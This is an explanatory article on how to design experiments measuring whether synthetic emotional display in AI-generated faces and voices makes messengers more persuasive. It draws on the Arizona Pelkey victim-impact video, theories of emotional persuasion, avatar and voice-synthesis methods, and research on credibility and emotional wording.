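# Measuring how much synthetic emotional expression adds to the persuasiveness of AI-generated messengers

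## Background: displayed emotion, persuasion and synthetic messengers

Synthetic emotional expression is emotion that a generative model puts into a face or a voice. The model can make an invented newsreader, a cloned politician or a dead relative say the same sentence in a flat, warm or tearful way. A messenger is the person or figure, real or generated, who appears to deliver a message, and how much the displayed emotion adds to the messenger's persuasiveness is an open question. The question arose in an Arizona courtroom in May 2025, when a man was being sentenced for manslaughter.

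Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, at a red light in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote a statement as she thought her brother would have spoken it, and her husband and a business partner used several AI tools to make a likeness of Pelkey deliver it. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, reported that they had a few days, a funeral photograph and about four and a half minutes of video to work from. The likeness first explained that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said it believed in forgiveness. The tone was light. The makers added a laugh, the script ended with Pelkey going fishing, and Popular Science's *This man was killed four years ago* quotes a line telling the audience to stop worrying about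 wrinkles. Neither report mentions tears or a breaking voice, and little in the script calls for them.

The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI," called the forgiveness genuine and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years. On September 30, 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas* (No. 1 CA-CR 25-0191), the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reported that the court had found the video to carry "undue emotional weight". That phrase came from Horcasitas's argument, as reported by both Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, and Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*. The court based its decision on reliability, reasoning that the video presented what the sister imagined as if it came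 from the victim, and that announcing it was AI did not fix the problem.

The panel also concluded that the video had influenced the judge. It conceded that the record did not show exactly how, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Its evidence was the judge's praise for the video, which shows that Lang liked it but not that he would have chosen a different sentence without it. Even the direction of any influence is unclear. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7. Lang remarked that he had not heard Pelkey asking for the maximum, and then imposed the longest term he could. The forgiveness may have softened him too little to change the sentence, or seeing Pelkey move and laugh may have made the loss more vivid and pushed the sentence up. Ten people had also spoken on Pelkey's behalf before the video played, and any of them may have influenced him more.

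The parties also disagreed about what gave the video its power. The family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, pointed to the words, telling Kim that she expected the video to affect everyone because it was a message of forgiveness. Horcasitas blamed the delivery, in particular the "lifelike" recreation. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family answered that the video was no different from any other at a sentencing.

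Experiments with judges could show who was right. If one group read Wales's script on paper and another watched the video, the difference between the sentences they gave would be a modality effect, which is a difference in an outcome between text, audio and video versions of the same content. If instead every judge watched the avatar speak the same script, but it spoke flatly for half of them and with warmth or in tears for the other half, the difference would be the effect of displayed emotion. Testing a claim about synthetic tears requires measuring this second effect.

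The resentencing will supply neither. Wales told Gault that she was prepared to read the script aloud herself, before the same judge. That would change the messenger, the medium and the display at once, and Lang, the only audience, has already seen the video, so nobody will be able to say why if the new sentence is nine years.

### Displayed and felt emotion; belief, attitude and sharing

Displayed emotion is emotion that an observer can see or hear in the messenger, such as fear in an avatar's trembling voice, whether or not anyone feels it. From here on, felt emotion means what the audience member experiences. A viewer's racing pulse, for example, is part of felt fear. In *Emotions on Our Screens*, Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov (2026) make much the same distinction and note that research on political communication has concentrated on felt emotion. A display can be very different from anyone's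 inner state. In the Pelkey video, the avatar voiced forgiveness, although Wales told Kim that she herself did not forgive Horcasitas ("I'm not there yet").

The case also illustrates the difference between two things that are often both called "authentic", a real recording and a sincere emotion. Perceived authenticity is how sincere the audience thinks the displayed emotion is. Lang called the forgiveness genuine moments after the figure had told him it was AI, so a viewer can know that a recording is artificial and still believe the sentiment in it is sincere. The defence lawyer, Jason Lamm, disagreed and called the video "inauthentic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*.

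The three outcomes are belief, attitude and sharing. Suppose a weeping woman says in a clip that a dam operator flooded her village without warning. Belief is how likely the viewer thinks it is that the operator gave no warning. Attitude is how much the viewer supports or opposes something, such as stricter rules for dam operators. Sharing is passing the clip on, though researchers often measure sharing intention instead, which is the viewer's stated willingness to share. A viewer can score high on one outcome and low on another. For example, someone who already wants stricter rules may share a clip he half suspects is false, while someone else may believe it and not share it.

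Experimenters also need to measure what an audience feels, because an emotional message may not make its audience emotional. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, criticise earlier work for confusing the mood a person brings to a news item with the emotion the item provokes. They measured both in 422 participants, asking about mood over the past few days and then, after each of 24 posts about COVID-19, about the emotions it had aroused. They measured belief by asking how accurate the news was, on a slider from 0 to 100%. The posts aroused fairly little emotion. Anger, the strongest response, averaged 0.93 on a six-point scale starting at zero. The posts were headlines with pictures, though, and a sobbing speaker may well arouse more.

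### Four ways a display can act on an audience

Displayed emotion may persuade viewers by spreading to them. Andrews and colleagues describe emotional contagion as a process in which observers automatically begin to mimic the person they are watching and end up feeling the same emotion, whether face to face or through news and social media. A distressed messenger should then make viewers sadder or more afraid, and those feelings should persuade them. This prediction is strongest for helping and policy attitudes, since sadness alone is a poor reason to believe the factual claim that a dam operator gave no warning. If people mimic faces regardless of their origin, contagion should also occur with an avatar that viewers know is artificial. If a display changes viewers' minds without changing what they feel, contagion is not the explanation.

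According to the psychologist Gerben van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information, people read an emotional display as evidence of how the other person sees the situation. Fear points to a threat, anger to someone at fault, and sadness to a loss. The theory also allows for contagion, but gives inference the larger role when observers have the motivation and capacity to think. Distress should therefore strengthen the belief that something bad happened to the speaker, provided that the audience thinks it is sincere. A generated figure has had no experiences for its tears to be evidence of, so the effect should disappear once viewers know the figure is synthetic. It might survive if they take the figure to stand in for a real person, as Lang seems to have done when he told the family they had "allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it".

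Audiences also expect different kinds of people to behave in different ways. In Judee Burgoon's expectancy violations theory, from communication research, breaking such an expectation draws attention to the person who breaks it, and observers then judge that person better or worse depending on how welcome the breach is. Distress should therefore help a messenger from whom people expect it, such as a bereaved mother, and hurt one from whom they expect composure, such as a central bank spokesman. The same reasoning makes calm risky for some speakers, which is why researchers have paid so much attention to how distressed a rape complainant appears. A neutral delivery can thus affect belief too. If viewers believe the tearful version of a clip more than the flat one, the tears may have raised belief, or the flatness may have lowered it.

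Displayed emotion may also arouse suspicion. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn the tactics that advertisers and others use on them, and respond differently once they recognise one. If so, distress should backfire to the extent that it looks useful to the messenger. A charity appeal could easily provoke this reaction, and so could a label disclosing that AI made the content, by reminding viewers that someone chose to include the tears. Viewers do seem inclined to be suspicious, since Andrews and colleagues found across six experiments that people rated emotional posts and quotes less authentic than neutral ones. But suspicion is not automatic. Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge, and nothing in Lang's remarks suggests that he thought less of the video because of it.

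These accounts are compatible. A single clip could both sadden viewers and make them suspicious, and the effects of these reactions on belief could cancel out. An experiment that measured only belief would then show no effect, even though the display had caused both reactions.

### How emotional speech and talking faces are made

Speech synthesis starts from a text and a sample of the target voice. A neural network trained on many hours of recordings turns the text into a compact description of sound, either a spectrogram (a chart of the voice's energy at each frequency over time) or a string of coded audio units. A second network converts that description into a sound wave. Much of the emotion in a voice lies in its prosody, meaning its pitch, loudness, pace and pauses. Users can control prosody with a label or a written direction, such as "frightened, out of breath", if the training recordings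 came with similar descriptions. They can also supply a reference clip, and the network will copy its manner of speaking while keeping the target voice, or they can have an actor perform the lines and convert the performance into the target voice, which preserves most of the actor's timing.

Software can often animate a face from a single photograph. One network predicts from the speech track how the lips, brows and head should move, and another renders the photographed face in those positions, frame by frame. The user sets the expression by choosing an emotion and its intensity, or by filming an actor whose movements the software transfers to the new face. Some newer video models skip these stages and generate picture and sound together from a written description. This is convenient but gives experimenters less control, because asking for a sadder speaker may also produce one who talks more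 slowly or looks older.

Pelkey's family made their video by combining image generation with voice cloning, according to Notebookcheck. SiliconANGLE (2025) traced the voice to a YouTube video in which Pelkey discussed post-traumatic stress disorder. The choice of sample can matter because a cloned voice may carry over some of the speaker's mood. Wales told Kim that the laugh was hard to recreate because most clips of her brother had background noise. Somebody had to decide that the figure would laugh. Leaving emotion out is also a decision, as when Arizona's Supreme Court announces its rulings through AI-generated presenters. Chief Justice Ann Timmer told Phoenix New Times that the aim was "as neutral a recitation as possible", even in cases of child molestation.

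### The vocabulary of experiments

Random assignment means that chance decides which version of a message each participant receives. With enough participants, the groups are similar on average in traits such as mood, politics and gullibility. Any later difference in belief must then come from the versions or from chance, and statistics can limit how much chance plausibly explains. Without random assignment, associations are hard to interpret. In an earlier survey, Martel and colleagues found that people who reported stronger emotions beforehand were more likely to believe false news, for 16 of the 20 emotion words tested. Lühring and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of false news for only two words, though their survey differed in topic, country and the period participants were asked about. Neither survey could show that mood was the cause, because neither assigned participants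 a mood.

The control group receives the comparison version, and the choice of that version determines what the experiment measures. If the control group sees no message, the difference between groups reflects the whole message, including its words. To isolate the effect of displayed emotion, researchers must show the control group the same messenger saying the same words neutrally.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect size. The commonest, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average:

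*d* = (average in emotional group − average in neutral group) / standard deviation

In the survey by Lühring and colleagues, participants rated the accuracy of the false items at about 23 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. If a tearful presenter raised that average to 26.2, the effect would be *d* = 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. A randomly chosen person who saw the tears would then give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The value of *d* also depends on which standard deviation the shift is divided by. The 16 used here is the standard deviation of participants' averages over twelve items. Ratings of any single item would normally vary more, so the same 3.2-point shift would give a smaller *d*.

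When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone shares a clip, the natural measure is a percentage-point effect, which is the difference between two percentages. If 20% of the neutral group and 25% of the emotional group share the clip, the effect is five percentage points. The same result can also be described as a 25% increase, which sounds much more impressive.

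## Building versions of a message that differ only in displayed emotion

Take again the woman who weeps as she accuses a dam operator of flooding her village without warning. To find out what the tears add, an experimenter needs two clips of her that match in everything else: the words, the face, the identity of the voice, the length and the claimed source. A caption that introduces her as a resident in one clip and as a campaigner in the other would spoil the comparison. If participants see one clip or the other at random, the effect of displayed emotion is a difference between two averages:

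effect of displayed emotion = average belief after the distressed clip − average belief after the neutral clip

The same subtraction works for attitude or sharing.

Length is hard to match because distressed people often slow down and pause, so making both deliveries equally long removes some of the emotional display. The experimenter can let the speech run at its own pace and add silent footage to the shorter clip, or fix the timing and accept a weaker display. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting studies would measure the effects of different displays.

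### Comparing synthetic and human messengers

The formula works equally well for a filmed woman and a generated one. Finding out whether tears do more for one than for the other takes four clips and a second subtraction, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (synthetic distressed − synthetic neutral) − (human distressed − human neutral)

If the answer is zero, tears add as much to a synthetic messenger's persuasiveness as to a human one's, and if it is negative, they add less. The invented numbers below are average ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely it is that the operator gave no warning. They include a group that only read the script.

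| Version of the message | Average belief (invented) |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 48 |
| Synthetic messenger, neutral | 57 |
| Synthetic messenger, distressed | 54 |
| Human messenger, neutral | 58 |
| Human messenger, distressed | 63 |

Tears raise belief in the human messenger by 5 points and lower belief in the synthetic one by 3, so the interaction is −3 − 5 = −8.

Suppose that the experimenter had only the plain text and the distressed synthetic video. The video beats the text by 6 points because switching from text to a calm synthetic speaker added 9 points and the tears then took 3 away. Attributing the 6 points to the tears would get the direction of their effect wrong, because the difference combines the modality effect with the effect of displayed emotion.

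Another mistake is to test human and avatar messengers separately, find a statistically significant effect only for humans, and conclude that synthetic tears do not persuade. The two effects may be nearly the same size, with one falling just short of significance, and only a test of the interaction between messenger type and displayed emotion can show whether they differ.

The interaction also assumes that both messengers look equally distressed. If the filmed woman sobs and the avatar only frowns, the interaction will be negative for a reason unrelated to the avatar being synthetic. The best way to prevent this is to create both versions from one performance. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) did this in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in two experiments with 2,000 participants, though they did not vary emotion. They took webcam recordings of people telling true or false stories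 about someone they knew, and showed each recording unaltered, retouched, or with a Microsoft Teams avatar in place of the speaker.

Participants trusted speakers less when they appeared as avatars. The drop was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when participants saw only avatars, and 0.08 when they saw avatars alongside ordinary videos. The share of stories that participants judged truthful did not detectably change in either case. This loss of trust cancels out of the interaction if it is the same for distressed and neutral avatars. It may not be the same, though, since a viewer who has just watched a real person cry may be more sceptical of an avatar's tears. Showing each participant only one kind of messenger avoids this problem, but a mixture is closer to what people see in a social media feed. An experimenter who wants a clean estimate should probably show each participant one kind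 and test the mixture in a separate experiment.

### Ways of making the clips

The simplest materials are photographs of actors. *DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) describes one widely available set, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, which shows 70 people with seven expressions each from five angles. Raters have already judged such photographs, so the experimenter knows that the sad face looks sad. But the experimenter cannot choose who expresses the emotion, and some actors are more expressive than others. A photograph also has no sound, so it could accompany a written news story but is a poor substitute for a spoken plea.

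Software that animates portraits can apply one actor's performance to any number of faces, so the performance doesn't vary from actor to actor. For an experiment on job interviews, researchers collected selfies from 159 students at a Swiss and an Indian university. They filmed an actor listening to an interviewer and transferred the actor's movements to every selfie, producing clips of about 12 seconds. The student looked at the camera, nodded and smiled in one version, and looked away without nodding or smiling in the other. A recorded interview question played over both.

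The 823 UK residents who rated the clips strongly preferred the expressive version, giving it 3.54 out of 5 for competence, against 2.80 for the inexpressive one, and 3.56 against 2.82 for warmth. The gap was larger for overall impression, which included willingness to hire, at 3.54 against 2.32. These are large effects (*d* = 0.87 to 1.12), and with 159 faces, no single face can account for them. They show that an animated portrait can change what viewers think of a person, but they are weak evidence about distress because the students were silent, the display was friendly, and viewers were not asked to believe any claim.

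The software also limited what the students could express. When the researchers tried broad smiles, teeth pierced the lips or appeared on top of them, so they settled for raised lip corners. The software would probably have failed at open-mouthed sobbing too. More recent systems can change a speaker's expression while keeping the mouth in sync with the words. In *Personalized Cross-Modal Emotional Correlation Learning for Speech-Preserving Facial Expression Manipulation* (2026), 25 people rated 70 clips covering seven emotions. Adding the new method to an existing system raised their ratings of realism by 28% on average and of mouth shape by 36%. These gains are relative to older software, so they don't show whether a viewer would take the result for an untouched recording. Both versions keep exactly the same soundtrack, which lets an experimenter isolate the effect of the face, but it also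 means the weeping woman would speak in a calm voice.

Fully generated avatars need no actor or volunteer. For *Assessing the integration of social information using AI-generated videos*, Compensis (2026) made 48 short clips with the commercial service D-ID, generating a portrait from a written description and then adding a sentence and a stock German voice. In 16 of the clips, happy and sad faces each delivered both good and bad news. For example, a worried-looking young woman reported either a bad grade or a passed exam. The 47 participants, nearly all women and mostly students, rated the plausibility and emotional intensity of each utterance from 0 to 100.

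Plausibility averaged 83.4 when face and words matched and 43.5 when they clashed. Intensity fell much less, from 64.9 to 55.4. People apparently compare a generated face's expression with the words, so an experimenter cannot pair any emotion with any script. However, the pilot cannot isolate the effect of displayed emotion, because no neutral face delivered the same good or bad news. Neutral faces instead delivered ordinary sentences such as "I love my dog", and scored 56.2 for intensity. That was not reliably lower than the 64.9 for matched emotional faces, which suggests that the expressions were rather mild or that much of the perceived intensity came from the sentences.

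*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) includes a practical script for recording the reference clips used in emotion-directed speech synthesis. Participants read four sentences happily, about a job offer or a delicious cake, and four sadly, about a lost pet or a failed exam, so that the researchers could clone their voices. Neural networks can also convert one finished recording into several emotional variants, as *The shallow of your smile* describes. Both methods can reproduce how a distressed voice slows and breaks, but they may also change the sound quality.

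Altering a real speaker's voice offers tighter control. DAVID, a free program built by Rachman and colleagues, applies a few audio effects to a recording or to live speech with a delay of less than 20 milliseconds. To make a voice sound sad, it lowers the pitch by 0.7 of a semitone and dulls the high frequencies. To make it sound afraid, it adds a rapid wobble and bends the pitch at the start of each utterance. The words, timing and speaker stay the same across the neutral and emotional versions. However, the emotion is less fully expressed, because a program working in real time cannot speed a speaker up or insert a sob. Given five options, English listeners recognised the sad version 43% of the time and the fearful one 42%, compared with 20% by guessing.

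Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, did something similar to faces during live conversation, using software to strengthen or weaken the smiles of 31 people on four-minute video dates. Participants thought their partner liked them more when the software had strengthened the partner's smile. Of these methods, only live alteration lets people talk freely, so it is useful for studying a persuader who replies. For a fixed message, a recorded clip is more convenient because the researcher controls the script.

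One sensible way to measure the effect of a weeping avatar is to record one actor delivering the script twice, once neutrally and once in distress, and use each performance to drive both the synthetic voice and the synthetic face. The voice and facial expression then come from the same performance, and the original footage can serve as the human messenger when testing whether emotion affects persuasion differently for human and AI messengers.

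### Checking what viewers perceive

A voice generated to sound frightened may not sound frightened to listeners, so a manipulation check should first establish which emotion people recognise. Raters should score several emotions, not only the intended one. Salehi, Sheshkal and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications*, asked 70 people to what extent two child avatars expressed anger, sadness, joy, fear and disgust, so they could see what viewers perceived when they missed the intended emotion.

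Intensity needs its own rating, because a distressed clip that viewers find only slightly sad is a weak test of whether tears persuade. Salehi and colleagues used their animation software's "exaggerated" setting after finding the standard expressions too subtle for short clips. Stronger expressions can look less natural, so ratings should also cover naturalness, lip sync, and how well the voice fits the face.

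Raters should judge these things on the finished clip, with sound, because the audio can affect whether a clip seems real. In *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026), 51 people rated 1,036 real and manipulated clips as real, probably real, probably fake or fake. One of the manipulation tools, KeySync, redraws the mouth in an existing video to fit a soundtrack. Raters judged 63% of KeySync's clips real or probably real when the soundtrack was authentic speech. With synthetic speech, the figure fell to 38%, ranging from 25% to 53% depending on the speech generator.

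The pattern did not hold for AvatarForcing, which animates a still image and did no better with authentic speech (43%) than with synthetic speech (48%). For LatentSync, another lip-synchronising tool, the reported jump with authentic speech is even larger than KeySync's, from 27% to 67%, but the figures contradict each other. The average rating of the LatentSync clips with authentic speech is given as 3.17 on the four-point scale, where 4 means fake. If two thirds of the ratings were 2 or lower, the average could not exceed 2.67. Many of the groups were also small, with 8 to 33 clips for each pairing of a visual tool with a soundtrack. Segna and colleagues also cloned the synthetic voices from donors other than the person on screen, so some of the lost realism may come from a voice that did not suit the face.

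Salehi and colleagues found that viewers who watched the sad avatars in silence rated their facial expressions as more realistic than did viewers who also heard them speak. Both avatars were children with the synthetic voices of young women, and this mismatch seems to have made their faces look less realistic. Experimenters who check a weeping face with the sound off may therefore overestimate how realistic it will look to participants who hear it speak.

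Suspicion of fakery is harder to measure, because asking whether a clip is fake suggests that it might be. The question should come last, and it should cover human clips as well, since people sometimes doubt those too. Raters in BabelFake accepted 87.6% of the genuine videos as real. If a distressed human draws more suspicion than a neutral one, part of the difference in belief may come from doubts that the recording is real rather than doubts that the distress is sincere.

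*Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* shows a gentler way to check for suspicion and the problem with excluding people based on the results. The researchers, who had secretly enhanced avatars' smiles, asked participants what they thought the study was about, and two coders looked for signs of suspicion in the answers. The researchers then removed four participants, all from the group with enhanced smiles. This partly undoes random assignment, because people in the other group who would have noticed the enhancement stay in. The coders also counted remarks that the avatar looked happy as detection, but in a study of displayed distress, participants are supposed to notice that the speaker looks sad. It is safer to record suspicion, keep everyone in the main analysis and report separately how the results change without the suspicious participants.

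Viewers can also fail to report a change that affects them. In the dating experiment, face-tracking software confirmed that the smiles had changed, but participants' ratings of how much their partner smiled did not differ reliably, and none of them noticed the manipulation. With only 31 participants, the ratings may have been too noisy to show a difference. Still, measuring the face or voice directly is a useful supplement to ratings, because it can show whether the manipulation failed to change the expression or viewers just didn't report the change.

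A separate group of raters should do most of this checking before the main experiment. If participants rate the speaker's sadness first, they will probably guess what the study is about by the time they rate their belief. If they rate it afterwards, those who disbelieved her may rate her as less sad for that reason.

### How a comparison goes wrong

Viewers may read distress as anger, since both can tighten the brow and raise the voice, and anger invites a different inference about what happened. Salehi and colleagues found that viewers often mistook anger for sadness when clips had no sound. Without sound, anger ratings for the avatar Emory's angry clip fell from 3.83 to 1.43 out of 5. Even with sound, viewers thought the other avatar, Amelia, looked more sad (3.71) than angry (3.11) while she complained of unfair blame. If raters find the weeping villager nearly as angry as she is sad,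 the experimenter needs another take, because either emotion could cause any effect on belief.

Adding emotion to a voice can also make it sound less natural. French listeners rated ordinary human emotional speech 64.9 out of 100 for naturalness, DAVID's sad voice 52.2, and its fearful voice only 22.0. That would matter even if fear itself didn't affect listeners' judgments, because Bild et al. (2023) found that people judged witnesses more negatively, and gave their evidence less weight, when the audio quality was low. An experimenter who compared the fearful voice with an untouched neutral recording might conclude that fear reduces belief when the wobble in the voice was the cause. A difference in naturalness between the two versions can signal this problem. The job-interview clips differed in the opposite direction, with the smiling students scoring 3.41 out of 5 for realism and the unsmiling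 ones 3.08.

One remedy is to use a weaker effect. At DAVID's lowest setting, the gap in naturalness between the fearful voice and human speech shrank from *d* = 2.66 to *d* = 1.20, though a fainter tremor is also less likely to persuade. Another is to process the neutral recording with the same software, making changes that degrade the sound equally but convey no emotion. Likewise, if the distressed version of a video is synthetic, the neutral version should be generated with the same tool.

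A neutral version may seem cold, for example if a villager describes the loss of her home in a flat voice. In the job-interview experiment, the comparison was a candidate who looked away while the interviewer spoke and never nodded, so some of the very large effect must be a penalty for apparent rudeness rather than a benefit of smiling. The researchers also generated clips in which the candidate simply looked at the camera. These would have been a fairer baseline, but the published comparison does not use them.

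Raters can score each version for how cold the speaker seems and how well the delivery fits someone in that situation. Adding a third version, in which the speaker is composed but visibly troubled, helps more. If people believe the troubled and tearful versions about equally but believe the flat one much less, then the flat delivery lowered belief and the tears added little.

Finally, the effect may come from only one of the faces. In silent clips, viewers gave Amelia's joy 4.37 out of 5 and Emory's only 2.91, so an experimenter who used one avatar would have reached a different conclusion about how well generated faces convey joy without a voice depending on which one they chose. Salehi and colleagues suspect that Emory's angular features explain the gap, but they cannot be sure, because the two faces also moved differently. Each avatar had its own speech system, and the software derived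 the facial movements from the speech, so this difference remained even with the sound off. An experimenter can address the problem by using as many faces and voices as the sample allows and giving each of them both the neutral and the distressed delivery. They can then calculate the effect for each face separately to see whether it comes from only one.

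## Measuring belief: when a distressed speaker is believed more, and when less

If the experimenter asks people who watch the two clips of the weeping villager whether they believe her, a yes could mean they think that she is honest, that the operator gave no warning, or only that something terrible happened to her. A viewer could think she is honest and still suspect that the siren sounded and she slept through it.

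### Choosing what to ask

It helps to ask viewers separately how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the speaker's house flooded and that the dam operator gave no warning, because even sincere tears are better evidence of a loss than of a missing warning. The experimenter could also ask about a claim that tears have no bearing on, such as the year the dam opened. If tears increase belief in that claim too, they have made her more credible in general, rather than only serving as evidence about the flood.

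Most experiments in this field measure credibility, which is the vaguest option. Rowsell and Colloff (2021), in *Are sad children more believable?*, point out that the term has no shared definition and is used interchangeably with reliability, trustworthiness and believability. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In one experiment, a professional actress recorded a rape complainant's testimony in six versions. Her story was either strong or less strong, and she showed emotion that suited it, no emotion, or emotion that clashed with it. Her display strongly affected how credible mock jurors (people who play the part of jurors in a study) found her, while the strength of her story did not. But when they estimated the probability of a guilty verdict, story and display contributed equally. A researcher who had asked only about credibility might have concluded that mock jurors ignore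 the evidence.

Attitude needs its own question as well, because averaging the answers would hide any difference between attitude and belief.

### The emotional victim effect

The best evidence that distress makes people more believable comes from research on rape cases, which often depend on whether the complainant seems credible. People tend to find distressed victims more credible than composed ones, which psychologists call the emotional victim effect. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) pooled 20 studies with 3,128 participants, who included police officers, judges, members of the public and mock jurors. Distress had a small to moderate positive effect on the complainant's credibility, which by convention means a *d* between 0.2 and 0.5.

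A pooled result can mislead if researchers publish only their successes. Nitschke and colleagues checked for this with a p-curve, which shows how the statistically significant p-values in a set of studies are distributed. (A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect.) When an effect is real, many of the p-values fall far below the usual threshold of 0.05. When researchers tried several analyses and kept whichever worked, the p-values tend to bunch just under that threshold. The p-curve suggested that selective reporting did not create the effect, though selective reporting could still have exaggerated its size.

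The effect did not detectably depend on whether participants were professionals or potential jurors, or on whether they read about the complainant or watched her. If reading that a woman sobbed works as well as seeing her sob, much of the effect occurs without a face or voice. But the lack of a detectable difference is weak evidence that the two are equal, because dividing 20 studies by medium leaves few in each group. A written account can also state that the woman was crying, whereas viewers have to notice it.

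Individual experiments vary more. *The influence on perceptions of truthfulness of the emotional expressions shown* (David, Hareli and Hess, 2015) cites one in which a witness's emotion did not sway judges, although the University of Queensland's *Emotional rape victims seen as more believable* (2019) lists judges among the professionals whom demeanour influenced. The 2015 paper also cites an experiment in which mock juries that discussed a witness's credibility favoured a neutral expression. This is a reason for caution in applying the findings to online clips, because most experimenters question viewers who have watched alone, while people on social media often see a clip alongside other people's comments.

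Results for male victims and for other crimes are mixed. An experiment with 81 law students found no effect of demeanour on the credibility of a man who reported an assault, but a sample that small can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.6 or more, so it could easily have missed one of the usual size. *Mock Juror Perceptions of a Male or Female Adult Rape Victim Crying* (2024) found that crying helped the victim and that the victim's gender made no significant difference. The researchers' statistical model suggested that crying made the victim more credible, which in turn made a guilty verdict more likely. The second step is less secure than the first, because the jurors were randomly assigned to see the victim cry or not, but how credible they found the victim was not randomly assigned.

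For child victims, Rowsell and Colloff found eight suitable studies with 2,148 participants in total, and in all of them a sad child was more credible. They discuss two explanations. One is that observers feel compassion for a distressed victim, which makes them more inclined to believe her. The other is expectancy violation, in which observers attribute a victim's unexpected calm to dishonesty rather than to her circumstances.

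The experiment with the actress supports the second explanation. Viewers found her less credible than transcript readers did when her delivery was neutral or clashed with the story. Suitable emotion therefore seems to have helped mostly by preventing this loss of credibility. But readers may have imagined a distressed voice, in which case the transcript was not an unemotional baseline.

Changing what people expect also seems to weaken the penalty for appearing calm. In *Complainant Credibility & General Expert Witness Testimony in Rape Trials*, mock jurors who received educational guidance were less likely to see a calm demeanour as necessarily a problem. It made little difference whether an expert gave the guidance near the start of the mock trial or a judge gave it at the end.

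Letting a witness's distress affect whether they are believed is a bias if, as Nitschke and colleagues assume, emotional demeanour is unrelated to honesty or accuracy. Rowsell and Colloff explain that trauma can leave one person tearful and another withdrawn or unable to concentrate. Viewers give weight to human tears even though they are poor evidence of honesty or accuracy, so they may do the same with an avatar's.

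### Emotional wording and false claims

Outside the courtroom, emotion can make people more sceptical. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected claims that fact-checkers had investigated and wrote a plain and an emotional version of each. Earlier researchers had mostly compared emotional posts with unemotional posts on other topics, so they could not separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the claim. Phillips and colleagues concede that even matched versions are imperfect, because adding emotional words changes a claim a little.

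Participants believed the emotional versions of the claims less, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In the first experiment, with 1,005 participants and three false claims, belief was 0.33 points lower on a five-point scale when there was no fact-check. In the second, with 1,002 participants and ten new claims, it was 0.36 points lower. Both experiments measured belief by averaging participants' answers about whether the claim was true and how far they agreed with it. The two answers were so closely related that separating them would probably have changed little, but this might not hold for a claim about a policy that people already support or oppose.

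A third analysis used earlier data from 509 people who had rated 32 headlines, half of them true, on a six-point scale. Emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.14, so participants became better at telling the two apart, by 0.21 points. But on these figures, emotional wording would make people's judgments less accurate overall if more than about 71% of the headlines they saw were true, because the smaller losses on true headlines would together outweigh the larger gains on false ones. Phillips and colleagues think most people do see more true news than false.

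The effect also varied widely between claims. It averaged −0.22 points across all 45, and the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.27. If they follow a bell curve, emotional wording would increase belief in roughly one claim in five. An experimenter who tested a weeping avatar with a single script could likewise happen to choose one whose effect is in the opposite direction from the average.

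The fact-checks reduced belief in the plain versions more than in the emotional ones. Phillips and colleagues think this is mainly because participants already doubted the emotional versions, which left less belief to reduce, and that some ratings may have been too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much further. The same result could otherwise suggest that emotion protects a falsehood against correction. To avoid this ambiguity, the villager's claim should be one that people who see only the neutral clip rate near the middle of the scale.

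To see whether emotional language also looks suspect outside an experiment, the researchers analysed 58,358 Community Notes, which are corrections that users of the social media platform X write for other people's posts. Users also rate each note's helpfulness. Software estimated how much of each note's language was negative. As that share rose from about 7% to about 60%, the predicted probability that a user would call the note helpful fell from 0.63 to 0.49. But helpfulness is only a rough measure of belief, and the notes were not written as matched versions, so the more negative ones may also have had worse sources or corrected posts that the raters liked. The posts being corrected drew more likes and reposts when they were more emotional, so engagement is a poor guide to belief.

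These results come from text with no visible speaker. Phillips and colleagues suggest that emotional language may make its author seem less educated. A woman who weeps while speaking in plain sentences might not give that impression. The researchers also asked participants to judge the truth of each claim, which people may not do while scrolling through a feed. They did not test memory. A viewer who doubts a speaker today may remember her next month but forget the doubt, and only a second, later measurement would detect this.

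### The employee who explained a failure

A visible speaker can also lose credibility by showing emotion. David and colleagues filmed an actor playing a software technician whose upgrade had crashed a customer's system for several hours. In a staged inquiry, he admitted skipping the required checks, said his supervisor had told him to skip them, or said he did not know what had gone wrong. He gave each answer neutrally, angrily or with shame.

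In the first experiment, 416 people were recruited to rate how much they believed the speaker, from 0 to 6. He averaged 4.10 when neutral, 3.31 when angry and 3.36 when ashamed, though the published statistics imply that this comparison included only about 267 people. A second experiment used two actors and 422 people, and the averages, in the same order, were 4.24, 3.08 and 3.41. Dividing the differences from neutral by the reported standard deviations gives a *d* of slightly over 0.5 in the first experiment and between 0.6 and 0.8 in the second, so emotion reduced belief at least as much as distress usually increases it for rape complainants.

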